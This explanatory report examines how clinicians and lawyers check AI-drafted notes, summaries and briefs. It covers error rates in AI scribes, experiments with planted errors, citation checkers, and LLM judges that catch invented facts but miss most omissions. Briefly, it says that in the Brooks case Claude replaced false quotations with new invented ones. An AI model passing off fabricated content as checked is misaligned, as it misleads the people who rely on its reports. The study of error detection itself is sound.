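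In the same survey, 61% of lawyers who personally use generative AI said it saves them at least an hour a week, most often between one and five hours. It's unclear whether they subtracted the time they spent checking its work, or whether they checked at all. People can also misjudge such savings, as the doctors in Stanford's discharge-summary pilot did. Bloomberg Law, writing about its own survey, says AI is no "efficiency bombshell."

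Checking a random sample of citations works badly for a court filing. If one of 20 citations is false and the lawyer checks five at random, the lawyer will miss the false one 75% of the time. It is safer to do the mechanical steps for every authority and save time on reading cases the lawyer already knows. For an internal list of cases to read later, even the mechanical steps can wait, because the lawyer will open each case before using it.

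## How do clinicians check drafts before signing?

A clinician who doubts a sentence in an AI scribe's draft can replay the conversation only if a recording still exists, whereas a lawyer can look up a cited case at any time.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a comparison in which the tools took about a minute to draft a note of a 15-minute visit. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it by typing or dictating, transfers it to the patient's record (often by copy and paste), and signs it.

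If the product keeps a transcript, the clinician can search it for a doubtful dose. Some products also let the clinician click on a sentence and hear the matching audio to catch misheard words. Storage times vary. In a Hawaii medical group's pilot of the scribe Abridge, the vendor kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days (Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). The Amsterdam hospital described earlier keeps audio for a week. The scribe that the healthcare company Capio uses in Sweden processes speech as it arrives and stores no audio (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*). Short storage protects patients' privacy but leaves clinicians little or no time to go back and check.

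Capio's scribe also enforces a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the record, and managers can monitor how often clinicians edit. The review period prevents instant approval, but a clinician could still approve a note without reading it.

### What memory can catch

A clinician who reads the draft within an hour of the visit can catch many errors. They know whether they examined the patient's abdomen, which drug they prescribed and whether the visit took place by phone. They may also remember which knee the patient pointed to, which an audio recording would not capture.

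Memory is less reliable for details that sounded routine, such as whether a cough began two weeks ago or three. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, points out that "do" and "don't" sound similar but have opposite meanings. One of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded her as vegetarian. A doctor reading that at the end of a long clinic could easily miss the error.

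Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the draft reminds the clinician of what is missing. Reading the draft first may make this worse, since the draft's version of the visit is then freshest in the clinician's mind.

Clinicians who check a draft from memory can't catch an error if they never had the right information. If a patient mentions poor hearing and the interpreter leaves it out, a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language will find nothing wrong with a note that also leaves it out. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were errors in translating what the patient said, and the scribes repeated eight and ten of those, respectively. A scribe that understood both languages could in principle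 have caught these ten errors, because the patient's own words were audible.

*For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to AI scribes, because their mistakes usually read smoothly, while speech recognition often turns a misheard word into nonsense.

### The UC Davis pilot

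In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of these drafts, usually on the day of the visit (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). In this assessment, an omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. A hallucination was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. An accidental inclusion was something from the conversation that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person.

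The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5.

| Error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The 23 ratings of 4 or 5 come from 19 drafts, or 5.3%, because some drafts had more than one serious error. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would receive about one potentially dangerous draft a day. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. One mistake rated only 2 could still cause trouble, because the draft told a patient to have blood drawn in one week when the doctor had meant one week before the next appointment.

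Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions). Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated consultations.

The physicians could judge well which omissions mattered, because they had been in the room and knew the patient. But the rates include only the errors they noticed. A physician who missed an error in the assessment would probably also have missed it in an ordinary review before signing, and it would then have entered the patient's record.

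The sample was also far from random. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested. Physicians short of time might have skipped the worst drafts, or reported only the annoying ones. The product may have changed in the more than two years since then.

### Is an unedited note an unread one?

The vendor in the UC Davis pilot also measured how much physicians edited the drafts, dividing the number of words they added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. Technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

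Some drafts need no changes, so the untouched notes don't necessarily mean that physicians signed without reading. The UC Davis physicians gave 68% of the drafts they assessed a perfect score for safety. In the Hawaii pilot, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 drafts needed no edits.

Software can also miss edits. In the Swedish data, 138,196 of 376,596 notes (37%) had no recorded edit. Users told Sanmark and colleagues that some clinicians had accepted the draft as it was, some had edited it after transferring it to the patient's record, and others had discarded it and written their own. The researchers could not tell how common each of these was.

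The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully a clinician checked a draft. Changing "warfarin" to "apixaban" alters one word in a 300-word note, about 0.3%, and could prevent a dangerous bleed. A doctor who rewrites half the note for style may still miss the wrong drug. The physician whose edits averaged 69.3% might have been unusually careful, particular about style, or given poor drafts by the scribe.

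Editing time is also an ambiguous measure of checking. The median for edited notes in Sweden was 93 seconds, measured from the first change to the last. A clinician who read a draft carefully for two minutes and changed nothing would have no recorded editing time.

Trends in editing could be more useful than a single figure. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes clinicians edit heavily or not at all, to detect changes in vigilance. In Sweden, neither the median editing time nor the share of unedited notes changed much after the first two months, so there was no sign that clinicians edited less as they got used to the scribe. If editing did fall, a hospital could compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, before the vendor deleted them, to find out whether the drafts had improved or clinicians had become careless.

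### Three minutes to correct a summary

The New York University study *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* tested how doctors check drafts when they have little time. Ten residents (doctors still in training) each had ten minutes to read a patient's chart. They then had three minutes to improve a summary of the hospital stay, without knowing whether a physician or an AI system had written it. The study covered 100 stays.

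As an earlier section reported, the residents changed less of the AI text than of the physicians' text. Senior physicians then compared the two edited summaries of each stay, again without knowing which was which. Two of them judged each pair, making 200 comparisons. They judged the AI summaries more complete, but found more confabulations, meaning hallucinated or erroneous entries, left in them:

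| Which edited summary had fewer confabulations? | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| The physician's | 52 (26.0%) |
| The AI system's | 19 (9.5%) |

Fifty-two comparisons favoured the physician's summary, but 43 of those did so only slightly. The senior physicians attributed many of the confabulations to awkward language or events in the wrong order.

William Small, who led the study, warned of automation bias in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, saying that AI can convince clinicians that its text is correct. The experiment is only weak evidence for this. The residents didn't know which summaries came from the AI system, so they could not knowingly have trusted it, although polished prose might have reassured them. The senior physicians also judged only the edited versions, so their ratings don't show whether the AI drafts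 started with more errors. If they did, the residents could have corrected both kinds of summary equally well and still left more errors in the AI text.

Three minutes also left little time for checking. The AI drafts averaged 282 words, which take over a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so less than two minutes remained to correct the text and compare it with the record of a four-to-eight-day hospital stay.

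The AI tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had to summarise its own summaries to fit their input limits. This repeated summarising often put events in the wrong order. That workaround is unnecessary with newer models. Since the study, NYU has linked each fact in a summary to the note it came from, as Stanford did with MedAgentBrief.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure detection directly by putting known errors into drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

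- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty reply unchanged. Only five caught the diabetic emergency, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI system's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

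The physicians seem to have caught omissions about as often as factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the three-scribe census, reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of each, in what appears to be the same experiment. That is surprising if omissions are harder to notice, but the missing warnings concerned emergencies that a physician should recognise from the patient's message, whereas an omission from a visit note may be one ordinary fact among dozens.

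These rates don't transfer directly to visit notes. The vaccination advice was out of date, so spotting the error took medical knowledge rather than a comparison with a source. The physicians also had each patient's short message in front of them, which should have made checking easier. But a doctor who reviews a visit note was at the visit, while these physicians didn't know the patients.

A randomised trial suggests that AI mistakes can mislead clinicians. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors added. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training had not fully protected them. However, the trial tested diagnostic advice, and doctors may find it easier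 to reject a false account of a conversation they took part in.

In the closest test of AI summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues at Stanford (2026, *CARE*) had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews with the source text beside them. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided. When software marked passages that the summary might have missed, they found 60.3% themselves. The study was small and preliminary, and some of the "missed" omissions may be facts that the clinicians saw and considered unimportant. Even so, clinicians working from memory would probably find fewer. If the UC Davis physicians also noticed only half of the omissions, their drafts contained about twice as many as they reported.

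*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites two other results. In a 2026 study, 12 radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in text, averaging 61.8%. A reader could detect these omissions from the text alone, as in "no evidence pneumothorax", so they were easier to catch than a missing allergy in an otherwise complete note. In a test where some notes had incorrect facts inserted, two physicians correctly judged whether a note contained an error 81% and 69% of the time. Those figures include correct judgments of error-free notes, so they aren't detection rates.

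All these experiments tell participants to review text, and some participants must have suspected a test. Clinicians might check less carefully in a busy clinic, or more carefully because a real patient could come to harm.

### How much time is there for checking?

AI scribes save less time than many clinicians expect. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users spent 1.7% less, which could easily be due to chance. The two products' confidence intervals overlap too much to show that Nabla saves more time than DAX. Users of both products reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

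The physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, they spent about a third less time on each of those notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar reduction of 28%, or about 73 seconds per patient.

A larger study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. It compared changes in the adopters' working time with changes in everyone else's. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes. Healthcare Dive gives these reductions as 10% and 3%, respectively. Time in the record outside working hours did not fall significantly, as Becker's reports in *How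 much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* The clinicians weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference could reflect who chose to adopt a scribe.

For a doctor who sees 20 patients in those eight hours, saving 16 minutes comes to 48 seconds per visit. That figure already accounts for any time clinicians spent checking drafts in the record. If they were only skimming, another 48 seconds of careful reading per visit would erase the saving. The record system's logs may also miss time clinicians spend editing in a scribe's separate app, which would make the real saving smaller.

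Replaying a single 15-minute visit would use up nearly all the time saved in a day. Linked audio makes checking practical because a clinician can listen to three doubtful sentences in about half a minute.

Simulations suggest that thorough editing takes much longer than 48 seconds. *For the record* cites an average of 4.5 minutes per draft, around three times the Swedish median. The Swedish figure excludes any reading before the first edit, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A draft that takes 4.5 minutes to edit can still save time if writing the note from scratch would take seven minutes.

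Andrews told TechTarget that clinicians may be given more work because they are expected to be more efficient, which may leave them less protected time to review drafts. If a clinic uses a 16-minute saving to see another patient, its doctors have one more note to check and no extra time to check it.

Clinicians can value a scribe even if it saves only a few minutes. Frequent users in Hawaii saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, and the full group reported large drops in mental demand and effort. Doctors who are less tired might check drafts more carefully, or the work might feel easier because they are thinking less about the note. The Hawaii study can't distinguish between these explanations.

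### What the signature means

Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, much as lawyers are responsible for the briefs they sign. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to make sure patients' records are clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. This duty is older than AI scribes and applies however the doctor produces the note. Andrews describes the same responsibility for American clinicians.

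Healthcare organisations add their own instructions. The Hawaii group had clinicians check each note for AI errors before filing it. Capio enforced the review period and also gave every user an hour's course on using the scribe safely. Taylor and colleagues call careful review "imperative" and recommend that hospitals run a pilot first to learn which errors are common locally.

Doctors have a duty to sign accurate notes, but that duty doesn't specify how to check them. The experiments suggest that doctors who read a draft from top to bottom will miss many omissions. A doctor could instead write down the diagnosis, any drug changes and the follow-up plan before opening the draft, then look for each item. This takes only a few seconds, but it wouldn't catch an omitted fact that the doctor had also forgotten.

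Andrews wants vendors to share accountability for accuracy. The argument for this is that doctors cannot inspect or repair the software, and a vendor that faces no consequences for errors has less reason to prevent them. The main difficulty is that even a fully liable vendor would need the clinician to check the note, because only the people in the room know everything that happened there. Shared accountability could still change what vendors provide. For example, a company held responsible for an omitted allergy would have more reason to keep the audio long enough for someone to check it.

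## Can software find the errors that people miss?

Software can quickly find invented cases and altered quotations. It also catches many unsupported statements but misses most omissions, which people struggle to find too. The table describes four kinds of automatic check.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The cited source is real | False quotations, misgrounding |
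| Quotation | The quoted words appear in the source | A party's argument presented as the court's ruling |
| Support | The source backs the claim | Omissions, errors in the source itself |
| Coverage | The output includes the important facts | Facts that the checker didn't think to look for |

### Looking up cases and quotations

Software can check whether a cited case exists without using a language model. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case law database CourtListener, launched a service for this in April 2024. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), a user can send about fifty pages of text at a time. The service extracts the citations, matches valid ones to court opinions and flags any that are invalid or ambiguous. The database had nearly ten million citations at launch. It now has 18.1 million, according to the *Citation Lookup and Verification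 API*.

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* explains that LawDroid's CiteCheck AI compares the citations in an uploaded file with public databases such as CourtListener and marks each one valid or invalid. A journalist tested it on the invented cases from *Mata* for LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025). In about 50 seconds it marked all of them invalid, some because the citation led nowhere and others because it belonged to a case with a different name. It also caught the fake citations the journalist had added to a real brief. These results are good, but the test was very small.

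An existence check can wrongly flag a real case if the case is missing from the database, which is most likely for new or unpublished decisions. A lawyer can clear the flag in a minute by looking the case up elsewhere.

Claude has been able to search CourtListener directly since May 2026. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) suggests using this search to verify citations. Doing so might have helped in *Brooks*, where Claude replaced false quotations with new ones.

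A quotation match searches the cited opinion for the words in quotation marks. It must allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers properly use to shorten a quotation, but it must not accept "policy" where the court wrote "purpose".

BriefCatch's RealityCheck does both kinds of lookup and more. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes how it first compares volume numbers, courts and case names with legal databases, without using AI, and then adds an AI-assisted analysis. Black adds that it looks for misquoted language and misstated holdings. BriefCatch ran it on the brief in *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit case that ended in a $2,500 sanction. According to IT Brief Australia, the company said the tool found every faulty authority that the court later named, plus seven more errors, including a citation that led to a different case. But a company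 can choose which brief to announce, and one brief can't show how often a tool misses errors or flags correct citations.

No independent comparison of these citation checkers appears to be public. Charlotin has also built a checker, PelAIkan, and posts sample reports from it beside some of the cases in his database. The reports show buyers what the tool catches in filings already known to be bad, but catching errors in those filings is easier than finding one false citation in an otherwise good brief.

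### Links and similarity scores

The simplest way software can help readers check statements is to link each one to its source, as Becker's Hospital Review says NYU Langone's AI summaries do. The software finds the passage, and the reader decides whether it supports the statement.

Links work well for catching a misread number but less well when the record contradicts itself. In the invented chart from an earlier section, a summary that wrongly lists warfarin could link to the copied line in the ward note, and a reader who opened only that link would think the summary was right. A fact that the summary leaves out has no link, but software can mark passages in the source that the summary may have missed, as in the small Stanford experiment.

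Clearbrief, a product for drafting court papers in Microsoft Word, scores how well each source matches the sentence that cites it. A low score can mean that the source doesn't support the sentence, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Clearbrief's report covers citations to both law and evidence, so it could flag a brief that misstates a deposition.

Clearbrief argues that its analyzer "cannot itself hallucinate a red flag" because it doesn't use generative AI. Such a tool won't invent a quotation, but its score can still be wrong. The sentence "the court reversed the increase" is very similar to "the court upheld the increase", and a lawyer who mixed them up would have made one of the errors in *Farris*.

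### A support check, step by step

A full support check gives a verdict on every statement. VeriFact, a research system from Stanford, does this for summaries of hospital stays. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the resulting facts.
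3. For each claim, a search retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best version, with the date and type of the note they came from.
4. A language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

"Not supported" covers contradictions and claims with only partial support. "Not addressed" means nothing in the record is about the claim, which could be an invention or something new that the doctor wants to add.

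One AI summary in the study described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and gave worsening septic shock as the reason for his breathing tube. The nursing notes showed that staff had put the tube in for procedures and taken it out soon afterwards, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". It labelled another claim, that the man had been vomiting, "not addressed". It labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims "supported".

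Splitting the text into separate claims can itself create errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. From this, the model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which that test can't show.

### How good is 93.2% agreement?

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients. Each patient had two accounts of their hospital stay, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. The final dataset has 13,070 statements (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*). Three clinicians labelled each statement after searching the patient's notes, and the majority label counted as correct. Fox and colleagues report that, in the published study, the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). In the 2025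 preprint, the highest agreement was 92.7%, for AI-written summaries checked sentence by sentence.

When most statements are correct, agreement with clinicians overstates how well a program finds errors. If clinicians had given the man's summary the same labels as VeriFact did, a program that approved every claim would have agreed with them on 90% of the claims without finding any errors.

VeriFact seems about as good as the average clinician at this task, which would be very useful in software that can check every summary. The preprint suggests that VeriFact is better, because two clinicians gave the same label to only 84.7% of the AI-written sentences. That comparison is unfair to the clinicians because their score measures agreement with one another, while VeriFact's measures agreement with a majority, which evens out individual mistakes. If all the clinicians' disagreements were two against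 one, the average clinician would have matched the majority on about 92% of sentences, helped a little by having a vote in it.

The clinicians also rarely agreed about which statements were unsupported. Among the individual claims in AI summaries that at least one clinician labelled not supported, agreement was 34.0%. A two-to-one split counts as 33%, so the three can seldom have rejected a claim unanimously. A checker therefore can't agree with all three clinicians on most of these claims.

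Like other checks against the record, VeriFact can count an old error as support for a claim, even after someone has corrected it in a newer note. It may also work less well on a draft that a doctor has edited. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on single claims to drop from 88.8% towards 79.2%, because doctors add things that the notes don't contain. A hospital would probably do better to run the check before the doctor edits the draft.

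### Comparing names and relationships

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, take a different approach to support in legal text. Their software extracts the entities from the source and from the AI answer, such as parties, dates, amounts and provisions, along with the relationships between them. It then calculates two shares:

entity grounding = entities in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all entities in the answer

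relation preservation = relationships in the answer that also appear in the source or question / all relationships in the answer.

The overall score is a weighted average, typically about 0.7 × entity grounding + 0.3 × relation preservation.

Under clause 12.3 of the invented software contract, the customer must pay a fee of two months' charges if it ends the agreement. Suppose an assistant writes, "The Supplier must pay a fee of two months' charges." Both the supplier and the two months' charges appear in the contract, so entity grounding is 1. But the wrong party is paying, so relation preservation is 0 and the overall score is 0.7. If the answer had named a company that isn't in the contract, entity grounding would have been 0.5 and the overall score 0.35. The score therefore falls much further for a wrong name than for a duty assigned to the wrong party, although a lawyer might well spot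 the strange name unaided.

Noël and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 questions and answers based on 25 leases and 25 appeal court opinions. They made false versions of the answers by swapping names or adding contradictions. The table gives the chance that each checker scored a random faithful answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

| Checker | Leases | Court opinions |
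|---|---|---|
| HalluGraph | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning | 0.60 | 0.54 |

BERTScore's poor results confirm that a false sentence can closely resemble its source. These results don't cover Clearbrief's product, whose scoring may work differently. HalluGraph was barely better on leases than the entailment model, an older and simpler technique.

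The test also suited HalluGraph, because it checks for swapped names. Entity grounding alone scored 0.87, and relation preservation alone scored only 0.65. A misgrounded citation usually contains the right names, so relation preservation would have to catch it. Performance fell to 0.85 on leases with convoluted clauses. It was 0.42 on a general test with short texts averaging 85 words, because most of them contained too few entities to compare.

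HalluGraph can't detect omissions. An answer that leaves out an important clause can still get a perfect score if everything in it comes from the contract.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Hospitals and vendors increasingly use LLM judges to check clinical text because human review is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, describes one that rated summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took around ten minutes. Its ratings were close to the physicians', but a doctor can't learn from an overall quality rating that a summary leaves out an allergy.

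In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured how well LLM judges find single errors in consultation notes. The researchers, who also ran the census of three scribes, started with notes they had corrected against the transcripts, then removed, added or changed a single fact. This produced 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or changed fact, which they compared with 112 clean versions.

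The study tested eight AI judges, all using the same GPT model. Their designs combined three choices: whether to ask only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether to request a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the clean note above the faulty one with a success rate of 0.79 to 0.94, counting ties as half. For omissions, the rate was 0.50 to 0.63, where guessing would achieve 0.50.

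In practice a judge sees only one version of a note. The design with the highest success rate for omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be chance. When asked for a yes/no verdict on completeness, the judge flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Judges probably miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to examine. A judge can compare a wrong dose in a note with the dose in the transcript, but if the note leaves out a clindamycin allergy, nothing in it prompts the judge to look for one. Some judges are also instructed to ignore omissions. The study includes a judge that the researchers' own company, Composo, uses in production, and its prompt states that omissions are not errors. Telling it to report important omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but it still flagged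 12.1% of clean notes.

A better model helps somewhat. Given the same simple prompt to check accuracy and completeness, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones, while the GPT model flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively. The GPT judges ran with reasoning switched off, which was not possible for Gemini, so extra reasoning may account for part of that gap. Gemini was still far better at finding additions and alterations than omissions.

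### Listing the facts first

The judge detects errors better when it is asked a specific question, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", than when it is asked an open one, such as "Is anything missing?" It can answer the specific question yes or no from the note.

The researchers built a coverage check on this idea. One model, which does not see the note, lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. Another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

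The list helps more when the judge assesses each fact separately. When the researchers gave a judge the list but asked for one overall score, its success rate on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised it to 0.79. A single omission is easy to miss in an overall score because one missing fact out of 38 changes the share of facts covered by less than three percentage points.

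The researchers found a cheaper version by accident. They had used software to rewrite a judge model's prompt automatically, and the winning prompt had the model list the facts and then check them one by one. This worked after they gave the model room to reason. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the version with separate steps.

On the test notes, the separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. The single prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Both did better on critical omissions, with the separate steps catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. In 57 cases, a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of these and the single prompt caught four. A doctor who read the whole note could often still find those facts, so missing them matters less.

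Both methods therefore still miss most omissions. The version with separate steps is also poor at finding invented content, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any true facts. It needs a second check that the source documents support each statement.

Models are good at judging whether a summary includes the key facts when people choose those facts. Grolleau and colleagues had physicians select the key facts for each hospital patient, and several models then voted on whether a summary included them. The models' chance-corrected agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. A hospital could use this method to compare products, but using it to check every patient's summary would require a doctor to list the key facts each time, which is much of the work of writing the summary.

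### How many flags are real?

The test notes had at most one planted error each, and real notes are messier, so the researchers ran three of their checkers on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission, and the census had found no errors in the other 174. On these notes, detection and false alarms both increased.

What this means for a reviewer depends on how common omissions are. Let *p* be the share of notes with an omission, *s* the share of those that the checker flags (its sensitivity), and *c* the share of the other notes that it correctly leaves alone (its specificity). Then

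share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Fox and colleagues confirmed an omission in 15.4% of the scribes' notes, or 154 in every 1,000. The single prompt caught 85.1% of such notes, or 131 of the 154. It also flagged 44.2% of the notes with no confirmed error, or 374 of the other 846. Of the 505 notes flagged for a reviewer, only 26% would have a confirmed omission. The table repeats the calculation for the other checkers.

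| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 1,000 notes | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 29.9% | 90.2% | 129 | 36% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 51.7% | 77.6% | 269 | 30% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 85.1% | 55.8% | 505 | 26% |
| Single prompt, stricter threshold | 32.2% | 94.8% | 94 | 53% |

A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would get about ten flags from the single prompt, and two or three would be correct. At two minutes each, checking them would take 20 minutes, more than the 16 minutes that scribes saved clinicians in the study of five US institutions. With the stricter threshold, the doctor would get about two flags a day, one of them correct, but two other notes with omissions would go unflagged.

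The true false alarm rate is probably lower than these figures. The 174 notes had passed a strict review that left out many arguable errors, so some "false" flags may point to real gaps. But the researchers chose the stricter threshold using the same notes they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. A hospital would need to set its own threshold using its own notes, especially as the single prompt's false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

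Support checks have the same problem. In the hand check at Duke, most of the claims the software flagged were true.

Citation checks can also produce mostly false flags, but this need not matter much, because a lawyer could clear each one in a minute. Suppose one citation in 100 is invented, and a lookup flags every invented one but also flags 2% of the real ones because it can't find them. About two-thirds of its flags would be false.

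How long a doctor takes to clear a flag also depends on how much detail it gives. The single prompt gives only a score, so the doctor has to reread the note and perhaps the transcript. The version with separate steps names the missing fact, such as "clindamycin allergy not recorded", which a doctor can check in a few seconds. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it appeared to name the same omission as the census, judging by the overlap in wording.
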